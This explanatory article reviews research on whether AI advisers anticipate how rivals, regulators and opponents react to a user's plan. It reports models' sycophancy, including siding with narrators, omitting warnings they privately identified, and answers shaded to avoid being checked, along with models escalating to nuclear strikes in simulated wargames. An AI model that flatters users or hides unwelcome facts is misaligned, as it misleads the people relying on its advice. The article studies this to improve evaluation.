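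An adviser's error adds to the distance only if it changes the plan's result. In the price-cut example, the rival's real unit cost is $6, so it will match the cut and the owner should keep the price at $10. An adviser who thinks the cost is $7 also expects a match and gives the right advice, so the distance is 0. An adviser who thinks the cost is $8 expects the rival to hold its price and recommends the cut. The owner then earns $330 instead of $400, so the distance is $70.

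It also shows when a small error is dangerous. In one of Handina and colleagues' examples, a player can be cautious, which always earns 0, or bold, which earns 1 if the opponent gives way and loses 10 if the opponent fights. The opponent gives way as long as the player is bold no more than a third of the time. The best plan is to be bold exactly a third of the time, which earns an average of 0.33 per round.

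Slightly inaccurate advice leads the player to be bold 30% of the time. The opponent still gives way, so the player earns 0.30 and the distance is only 0.03. But a similar error in the other direction might lead the player to be bold 35% of the time. The opponent would fight, the player would lose an average of 3.5 per round, and the distance would be 3.83. When the adviser is unsure of the opponent's exact limit, it should recommend staying safely below it.

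This measure suits simulations in which researchers know the opponent's payoffs or can run its program. It would be harder to use for real companies, because outsiders don't know their exact payoffs and companies don't always choose the best response. Handina and colleagues didn't test any language models. Their numerical example used predictions about poachers to guide park rangers' patrols.

The paper's theory shows why users may find it hard to protect themselves against bad advice. A cautious player might want to do nearly as well as possible when the advice is accurate, and otherwise to do at least as well over time as by always playing the best single action. The paper proves that no method can guarantee both in every game against every opponent of the kind it studies. If each player has two actions and the opponent adapts steadily, a player can check the advice by playing slightly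 more boldly and slightly more cautiously than it recommends and seeing whether the opponent's response changes. In some larger games, checking the advice takes about as many rounds as finding a good strategy without it.

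## Do models foresee how governments and institutions will respond?

A shop owner can test how a competitor reacts by changing a price slightly. He can't easily test a tax office or a court this way, so he depends more on his adviser's prediction. Institutions also react differently from a single competitor.

Suppose a town charges shops with ten or more employees $500 a month, and 300 shops must pay. An owner with twelve employees plans to avoid the charge by splitting his business into two companies of six, at a one-time cost of $3,000. If the rule counts each company separately, officials have to accept the split even if they dislike it, and the plan pays for itself in six months.

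If no other owner makes the split, the council may never notice. If 200 owners do it, the council will probably start counting companies with the same owner together, although it may wait until the next budget. If the new rule arrives after four months, the owner will have saved $2,000 but will be $1,000 worse off overall. Good advice depends on how many other people will try the same thing. A popular chatbot could cause the rule change by recommending the split to all 200 owners.

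The owner could ask for an exemption instead. A supplier can quietly give one customer a discount, but an official who exempts one shop may set a precedent for every shop in the same position. The exemption is worth $500 a month to the owner and could cost the town $150,000.

The council, too, can misjudge how people will react. Before introducing the charge, it might count 300 shops with ten or more employees and expect to collect $150,000 a month. But some owners will split their companies or stop hiring at nine employees. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy's effects, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique. An adviser makes a similar error by expecting the council to keep its rule however many people exploit it. This is a case of the static assumption.

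### Advice on satisfying a decision rule

Researchers call it strategic classification when people change the traits a decision rule measures in order to get a better result. For example, a lender might favour applicants with several credit cards because such people have usually repaid their loans. Applicants then open more cards, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

In the standard model, the institution first publishes a rule. A person with characteristics *x* then changes them to the *z* that maximises *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*), where *f* is the score under the rule and *c* is the cost of the change. The institution anticipates this and looks for a rule that will still pick the right people after these changes.

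*How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as advisers to people facing such rules. Each model advised 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings. In the income setting, the model read a person's profile and decided how much effort they should put into education and into working longer hours to improve their chance of a high income.

The models did not have access to the rule, a simple statistical formula fitted to real records. The researchers compared the models' advice with the choices of a theoretical responder who knew how each change would affect the score. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

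| Setting | Theoretical responder | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The models did well when the rule rewarded what most people would expect, such as computer skills in hiring. Under the stranger loan rule, the theoretical responder put most of its effort into taking out more property loans and even lowered its income slightly. GPT-5 recommended less debt and a higher income, which would impress most lenders but barely changed this score. The models apparently relied on general knowledge of what such institutions want, and they had no information from which to work out an unusual rule.

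The theoretical responder is also a poor standard for good advice. The prompts defined the cost as half the square of the effort and the benefit as the rise in the probability of success. Based on the average efforts Xie and colleagues report, the theoretical responder in the income setting incurs a cost of about 0.50 for a benefit of 0.023. Following GPT-5's advice incurs a cost of at least 0.25 for a benefit of 0.014. In both cases, the person would have been better off doing almost nothing. The formula for the theoretical responder rescales the rule's slope to a fixed length, which exaggerates the benefit of effort when effort barely changes the score.

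The rule also stayed the same after all 1,000 people had followed the advice. If an employer has 100 jobs and every applicant's score rises by 0.31, the same 100 people still rank highest, even though everyone has made the effort. An employer that noticed the rise might demand a higher score, or stop relying on self-reported years of coding experience. The experiment therefore tests whether models know what institutions reward, but leaves out how an institution would react.

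### Regulators that change the rules

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that look for profitable ways around the rules. In one version, a regulator responds to them, learning by trial and error. This regulator reduced harm compared with fixed rules, but it changed its rules more often than any other regulator in the simulation. According to the paper, it may have had too little training. An adviser facing such a regulator would find it hard to predict how long a loophole will last, but the results don't show whether a language model could predict the rule changes.

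This simulation was the closest thing a search found to a test of whether models foresee a regulator's reaction to a user's plan. The search did not cover courts, employers or voters, so studies of those may exist.

Regulators and courts should be easier to study than private companies, because they publish many of their decisions and reasons. For mergers announced after a model's training ended, researchers could show the model each plan, ask how likely the regulator was to block it, and compare the answers with what happened. They could also ask which concessions would change the regulator's mind. The published cases would be a biased sample, though, because companies often drop plans they expect a regulator to block.

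A model has to identify the right regulator before it can predict how that regulator will react. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that seven models tended to infer the country from the language of the question. When they had to give one direct answer, the models assumed American institutions in 74.5% of their answers to questions in English. A business owner in Dublin who asks about buying a competitor but doesn't name the country could get a prediction about the wrong regulator.

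### A nuclear crisis between two models

There is more evidence about governments, but most of it comes from models acting as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. A single leader ran each government, with no cabinet or parliament to slow decisions, so the simulation is closer to a contest between two rivals than to a test of how institutions behave.

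On every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action, and stated its confidence and the risk of a misjudgement.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, and explained how the action fitted the forecast.

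Both sides then acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

The prompts required the models to assess their opponents, so the content of those assessments is better evidence of skill than the fact that they made them, though a model could assess its opponent correctly and still choose badly. Claude noticed that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude sometimes escalated suddenly, but attributed this to poor self-control, while Claude's own explanations suggest that it was deliberate.

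The forecasts were fairly accurate on average:

| Model | Average error in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

However, a 50-point margin is wide at the lower end of the scale. Formal diplomatic protests score 3 and border incursions score 50, so a model that expected a protest and got an incursion still counts as accurate. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so it is hard to say how much skill the figures represent.

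The forecasts also concern moves the opponent was going to make regardless of the model's action. Both sides moved at once, so the opponent could react to that action only on the following turn, and the models did not have to predict the reaction before choosing, whereas an adviser does.

### When the opponent had a reason to change

The worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against the other models. When it faced a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight.

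GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to expect it to escalate so far. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to winning and expected GPT-5.2 to make a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion (250 points). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack (100), partly because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes (725).

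Both opponents relied too much on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, although the deadline had given a losing player a reason to change. Claude had written that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, but its forecast didn't fully reflect this. Payne gives no separate accuracy figures for games with deadlines, so it is unclear how typical these failures were.

Better forecasts did not reliably lead to better choices either. Claude had the lowest average error and won the most games, eight of twelve against other models, but three models are too few to establish a connection. GPT-5.2 sometimes predicted that its opponent would take restraint for weakness but stayed restrained anyway. Its later wins seem to have come mainly from escalating more readily.

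Winning is also a doubtful measure of good judgement, because the game gives territory to the side that escalates further. A nuclear strike could be a good move under these rules even if it would be a catastrophe for the country. Escalation usually failed to make the other side back down. Of 285 explicit conditional threats, 27% led to de-escalation on the next turn. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

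At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the simulation raised it.

### How much of the escalation came from the game?

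Payne included random accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make things worse and that they produced two of the three all-out wars. It also notes that each model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is much higher because a single nuclear strike by either side is enough for a game to count.

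The scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included the line "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The scenarios with deadlines also described greater dangers than those without, so Payne's comparison can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. With only 21 games, chance may also explain some of the differences between models.

League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and got a different result. Their models could set their own goals and describe any move they liked, and they found ways out of the crisis even when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson therefore suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation,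 but they ran each version only a few times. Free choice of moves could also explain why their models were more restrained than Payne's.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to models' training texts as an explanation. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials discuss their doubts in private. If this explanation is right, models would also tend to overestimate how aggressively real governments will respond. Payne's results can't test this, because the opponents were other models trained on similar texts.

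League and Dawson report that in a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way could give a convincing forecast of a government's reaction without taking the user's plan into account.

### Advising a government

Models look more cautious when they recommend a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a real country should do in 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. These models weren't playing against an opponent over many turns and had no territory to win, so the contrast with Payne's results doesn't show that models are generally more cautious as advisers than as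 players.

The recommendations depended heavily on which country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An adviser to another country could use the same knowledge to predict how China would respond, but the benchmark doesn't test such predictions.

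*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a scenario in which the other side cannot respond. The prompt states that a nuclear launch wins immediately and that "There is no retaliation". Repeating the test with retaliation possible would show whether that possibility affects the model's advice.

Jensen and colleagues' questions about arms control came closer to revealing this. The original questions offered only two choices, to cooperate with an agreement or not, which left no room for advice that depends on what the other side does. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. For example, a country might agree to limit its weapons only if the other side accepts inspections.

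## Is leaving out other actors a form of sycophancy?

The models in Payne's crisis games forecast the opponent's next action on every turn because their prompts required it. People who ask for advice rarely ask for a forecast. A shop owner who likes the idea of cutting his price to $9 may only ask how to announce it, and the answer can leave out the rival even if the model could have predicted the response. Sycophancy explains the omission if three things are true:

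1. The model predicts the reaction when someone asks about it neutrally.
2. Its advice leaves the reaction out or plays it down.
3. It would have given the reaction its due if the user hadn't liked the plan.

If the third condition isn't met, the omission has some other cause. For example, a model that recommends differentiation to every company isn't adjusting to what a particular user wants.

Understating a rival's likely reaction can be as harmful as leaving it out. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the rival matches the price cut. Cutting then earns the owner an average of $366 a month, so he should keep his price and earn $400. If the chance were 10%, cutting would earn an average of $438, so he should cut. "Your competitor may respond, so keep an eye on their prices" is true in both cases, so it doesn't help him tell which one he is in. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a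 small study of ambiguous social situations, 63 of 72 answers used words like "maybe" but still based the advice on a single interpretation.

This kind of sycophancy would be hard to detect. The advice may contain nothing false, and an owner who hasn't thought about his rival won't notice that the model left the rival out. Even if the plan fails, the owner may blame bad luck.

Many tests would also miss this omission, because they check whether a model agrees with something the user said. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count omission as a form of sycophancy. Their seven-step scale runs from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing, and omission falls just on the agreeable side of neutral. But their grading starts from a claim in the user's message, and an owner who writes only "I'm cutting my price to $9" has made no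 claim about the rival.

*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) rejects the word "sycophancy" because it implies motives a model doesn't have. It prefers "complacency", a tendency not to question what the user says or look for information that might correct it. The objection to the word doesn't affect the three conditions, which concern only behaviour. But complacency is also a rival explanation for the omission, since a complacent model would leave out the other shop even if the owner had no opinion about the price cut.

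### Rewarding advice before anyone knows the result

Companies train models partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Suppose one answer praises the price cut and suggests a slogan, while the other warns that the rival will probably match it and cost the owner $70 a month. A rater who likes the plan may prefer the first answer. The rival would respond weeks later, if anyone carried out the plan, so its response can't affect the rating. After many such comparisons, a model could learn that warnings about other people's reactions score badly.

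Ratings from ordinary users can have the same effect. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an unusually sycophantic update, which it blamed partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (cited in Cheng and Reshidi, 2026, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*).

The evidence that raters prefer agreement is mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for sycophancy in social situations, found that the datasets companies use for preference training implicitly reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in three datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

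Some of this preference was justified, because raters often favoured agreement when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. How much this training encourages sycophancy therefore depends on who rates the answers and what the company asks them to judge.

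Companies also use models to rate answers, and the rating instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

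The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Neither experiment shows whether raters mark an answer down for mentioning a competitor. A rater who doesn't own the shop has little reason to resent the bad news, and may even reward the warning for its thoroughness.

### Answers that escape checking

Cheng and Reshidi show mathematically that sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises, and the user doesn't know whether it is. The argument has five steps:

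1. An honest answer is a compromise between what the user already expects and what the AI's evidence suggests. The more reliable the evidence, the more weight it gets.
2. A highly reliable AI therefore often gives surprising answers, while the honest answers of a less reliable one stay close to the user's expectation.
3. A less reliable AI can look better by exaggerating, which moves its answers further from what the user expects.
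4. Checking an answer hurts the less reliable AI, because its answers tend to be further from the truth.
5. If users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones, the company gains by making the answers less surprising. When this incentive outweighs the one to exaggerate, the AI becomes sycophantic.

Suppose the shop owner expects the price cut to raise his profit by $50 a month, but the AI's evidence points to a loss of $70, which is $120 below his estimate. An AI as reliable as advertised might weight its evidence at 97% and answer 50 − 0.97 × 120, a loss of about $66. A less reliable one might weight the same evidence at 30% and honestly answer 50 − 0.3 × 120, a gain of $14. The table uses the paper's formulas and these two weights, which come from its numerical example.

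| How the owner checks answers | Best answer for the company of the less reliable AI |
|---|---|
| Never | Loss of $15 |
| One answer in four, at random | Gain of $7 |
| Every answer | Gain of $12 |
| Surprising answers much more often | Can be between the honest $14 and the $50 he expects |

In the first three rows, the AI exaggerates the bad news. Only the last allows sycophancy.

To see why, suppose the advertised reliability is nearly perfect. The company then does best by minimising, approximately,

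(chance of a check) × (*v* + *s*²).

*v* measures how uncertain the AI's honest estimate is, and *s* is how far the answer moves from that estimate towards the owner's expectation. Let *v* be 1,600, which corresponds to a typical error of $40. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of checking the honest answer, and this chance falls by 0.3 percentage points for every dollar the answer moves towards his expectation. The honest answer scores 0.5 × 1,600 = 800. Moving it by $5 lowers the score to 0.485 × 1,625, or about 788, so the company prefers an answer of $19 to the honest $14. Moving it by $15 raises the score to about 830, because the larger error a check would reveal outweighs the lower chance of a check.

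In the paper's numerical example, the chance that an answer is checked rises from zero for completely unsurprising answers to 25% for very surprising ones. About 85% of the AI's estimates in the example lead to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fades when the AI is nearly as reliable as advertised or knows almost nothing about the topic. Removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the incentive to be sycophantic.

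The paper contains no data from language models, and it assumes the company knows how reliable its AI is on each topic. Each answer in the paper's model is a single number, so the model can explain why an AI would understate the chance of a price match but not why the AI would never mention the rival.

Advice about plans may also reverse the pattern of checking. An owner who hears that the price cut is a good idea will probably make it and see how the rival responds, while one who hears a warning may never test it. The pleasing answer would then be tested more often than the warning, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate the danger. But an owner who doesn't like the answer may ask a friend or another chatbot before deciding. The argument applies to strategic advice only if these second opinions matter more than seeing how the rival responds.

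### Taking the side of whoever tells the story

The best-known evidence of sycophantic advice concerns personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

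Two experiments with 1,604 people then measured the effects. In one, participants read about a conflict and an AI's answer. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers made some of the AIs sycophantic and others not. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% better, which supports the idea that raters reward pleasing advice.

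In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This shows that sycophancy and leaving people out can go together. But the researchers had deliberately made this AI sycophantic, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models leave people out. Considering how a friend feels is also different from predicting what she will do if the user refuses to apologise, and the experiments didn't measure how the other person responded.

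Other studies test whether a model sides with whichever party is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 pairs of stories. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes her "much-needed night". A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both narrators of wrongdoing. DeepSeek did so for 43% of pairs on its consumer website and 82.3% through the interface that developers use. The other results generally showed more sycophancy on the consumer websites, so tests through the developer interface may underestimate what most people experience.

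A model could find both narrators blameless because each leaves out something damaging. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested 60 disputes and ruled this out by including both sides' full accounts in every prompt. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side". On average, the label shifted GPT-4.1's verdict enough to turn a 1% chance of siding with someone into a 99% chance. It had an even larger effect on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect varied a lot between disputes, though, and in a minority of them GPT-4.1 was biased against the user.

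The researchers also showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that hadn't been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted this verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. This is close to the evidence the omission hypothesis requires, because the unwelcome answer was available and the model gave it less often. But the difference is only seven percentage points, and the model was judging a dispute rather than making a prediction.

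Siding with the narrator could also distort predictions. If the owner describes his rival as lazy, a model that accepts this will underestimate the chance of a price match. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, looked for a similar problem in legal advice. They turned 461 real court cases into consultations and tested 26 models on them. Each model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal analysis. On average, the client's version conflicted with the court's on about 69% of the facts.

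The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for its legal reasoning. Models often accepted the client's story and turned it into an analysis that favoured the client. However, they did worst with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. If sycophancy were the main problem, we would expect them to do worse with pushy clients. Missing information probably explains much of the weakness.

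### What a model remembers about the user

Many chatbots store information about their users, from which a model can infer what a user hopes to hear even if the question is neutral. To measure the effect, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked models for advice on the same kind of Reddit conflicts, with and without this material. A summary of the user raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT 5.1.

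Only part of the increase in agreement comes from knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two effects more clearly by testing 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the question.

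Memory could also improve strategic advice. If stored conversations describe last year's price war, the model has better evidence about the rival than it would from today's question alone. These studies didn't measure this benefit, because none of their questions required facts about another actor that appeared only in the stored conversations.

### Seeing a mistake and keeping quiet

A user can also mislead a model by suggesting the wrong cause of a problem. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the real problem is a rattling engine. They took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a plausible but mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in..." followed by the wrong file, without changing the original task or its correct solution.

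All five models tested did worse with the bad advice on most of the benchmarks. The largest fall was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on a set of command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the bad advice on one set of programming tasks.

The clearest evidence that a model can identify something unwelcome and leave it out comes from simulated customer service, where researchers compared three Gemini models' private reasoning with what they told the customer. The models identified the problem with the customer's suggestion in about 92% of conversations. In 23% to 34% of those, depending on the model, they didn't mention it to the customer.

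When the simulated customer insisted on the mistaken idea, the models voiced disagreement more often, and the share that kept quiet fell to between 15% and 26%. We would expect a model that was avoiding conflict to do the opposite, so the experiment doesn't show that the models kept quiet to please the customer. Perhaps an insistent customer makes the disagreement harder to skip over, while a model with an easy-going customer gets on with the task.

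Across the benchmarks, when models followed the bad advice, they usually accepted it as fact without examining it (54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model). They expressed doubts and complied anyway in only 2% to 19%. Wu and colleagues therefore provide more evidence of complacency than of deliberate silence. In the shop example, a complacent model would accept the owner's view that his sales are low because his prices are too high, without considering what the rival is doing.

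### Slanted advice and people's choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured omission more directly than any of these studies. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed the arguments on each side and checked which ones the chatbot raised.

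Over whole conversations, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Its first replies showed a similar slant when the opening messages differed only in the user's leaning. The paper's estimates imply that these replies included about 31% of the arguments on the user's side and 20% of those on the other side. The chatbot raised the arguments it tended to leave out more often for users who leaned the other way, so a lack of information can't explain the difference.

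These figures also show that most omissions weren't sycophantic. The first replies left out about 69% of the arguments users would have liked to hear, because a short answer can't cover everything. A missing warning about a rival is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of sycophancy.

The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the slant has not grown since 2024.

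Yet on average, the slanted advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, had no significant effect in either direction. Participants also found it slightly less useful than the ordinary one, so companies may have little to gain by making their models more sycophantic.

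Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments while making allowances for its flattery. But a shop owner can allow for flattery only if he notices it, and he won't notice that the model has left out a rival he hasn't thought of himself.

A smaller experiment also found no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some to another participant and some to nobody. The AI affirmed what the user wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Planned donations averaged £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

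But the AI's recommendations did change. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated the users' perspectives.

A finding that advice doesn't change people's choices is also compatible with the omission hypothesis. An owner who has already decided to cut his price will cut it whether he gets advice that ignores the rival or no advice. He loses $70 a month because he didn't get the warning that would have changed his mind. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare sycophantic advice with good advice as well as with no advice.

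### Did anyone react to the user's choice?

Most of these studies show sycophancy in general. Only one includes a task in which another person responds to what the user does.

| Study | Other party | Does the other party respond to the user's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Someone in conflict with the user | Not measured |
| Klem and Peters | The other side of a Reddit conflict | No |
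| Christian and Mazor | The other side of a written dispute | No |
| Zhang, Shi and colleagues | A court | No, it has already ruled |
| Jain and colleagues | People in Reddit conflicts | No |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | None needed | No |
| Wu and colleagues | None; the customer is the user | No |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Other participants, in 6 of 30 tasks | In one task |
| Maier and colleagues | A charity | No |

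The exception is a disclosure game in which the user knows a number and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guesses it. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the user earns more for a high one. Hiding a low number would earn the user more if the receiver then made an average guess, as the static assumption implies. But receivers may suspect that people hide only low numbers, and guess low whenever someone hides one.

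A good adviser would warn a user who wants to hide their number that the receiver might be suspicious. The chatbot's effect on choices was not significantly different in strategic tasks, but that comparison combines the disclosure game with three games in which nobody sees the other players' choices before choosing. It doesn't show whether users who wanted to hide their number were less likely to get this warning. The researchers recorded which arguments the chatbot raised in every conversation, so their data may show whether they were.

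## How can sycophancy be told apart from a capability limit?

When a model approves the price cut without mentioning the other shop, we can't tell why from the answer alone. The model may be sycophantic, or a capability limit may keep it from predicting that the other shop will match the cut. It may also be able to predict this when asked but fail to apply that knowledge to the plan, no matter whose plan it is. Or it may take "Help me launch my price cut" as a request to improve the plan, not to judge it, as many human assistants would.

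These explanations predict different results when researchers change the question:

| Explanation | Does it matter whose plan it is? | Does the model predict the match when asked directly? | Does a request to judge the plan help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Yes, it mentions the rival less often if the plan is the user's | Yes | Only partly, because the user still likes the plan |
| Capability limit | No | No | No |
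| Failure to use knowledge | No | Yes | Very little |
| Reading of the request | No, if the wording stays the same | Yes | Yes |

The request to judge the plan should not mention other shops. If the user writes "Tell me whether this is a good idea" and the model then brings up the rival, the model had read the original request too narrowly. "Consider how other shops will respond" supplies part of the reasoning the adviser should do, so it would also help a model that fails to use its knowledge.

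### A test with invented figures

Suppose researchers put the price cut to a model many times in three versions. These figures are invented to show the method.

| Version | Answers that correctly predict a match |
|---|---|
| The user asks for advice on his own plan | 30% |
| The user asks for advice on a stranger's plan | 60% |
| The user asks directly what the rival will do | 90% |

A perfect adviser would mention the match every time. The model mentions it 30% of the time on the user's own plan and 60% of the time for a stranger, and it predicts the match 90% of the time when asked. The 30-point gap between the user and a stranger points to sycophancy. The 30-point gap between mentioning the match for a stranger and predicting it when asked comes from a failure to use knowledge, from how the model interprets the request, or from both. The remaining 10 points are a capability limit, because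 the model gets the answer wrong even when asked.

The researchers could divide the middle 30 points by adding "Tell me whether this is a good idea" to the stranger's version. If the rate rose from 60% to 80%, 20 points would be due to how the model interpreted the request and the other 10 to its failure to use knowledge.

This split needs several assumptions:

- **Every mention reflects a prediction.** A model might add "competitors may respond" to all its business advice. Researchers can check this with a rival whose unit cost is $8, which earns more by holding its price. A model that predicts a match there too is following a rule of thumb.
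- **Ownership changes only what the user hopes to hear.** People usually want help with their own plans and opinions about other people's, so the label may also change how the model reads the request.
- **The stranger's version is free of sycophancy.** A user who asks about someone else's plan may still seem to admire it.
- **The direct question tests the same ability as the advice.** It names the rival, which an adviser normally has to do alone. Asking "Who might react to this plan?" would show whether the model can do that.

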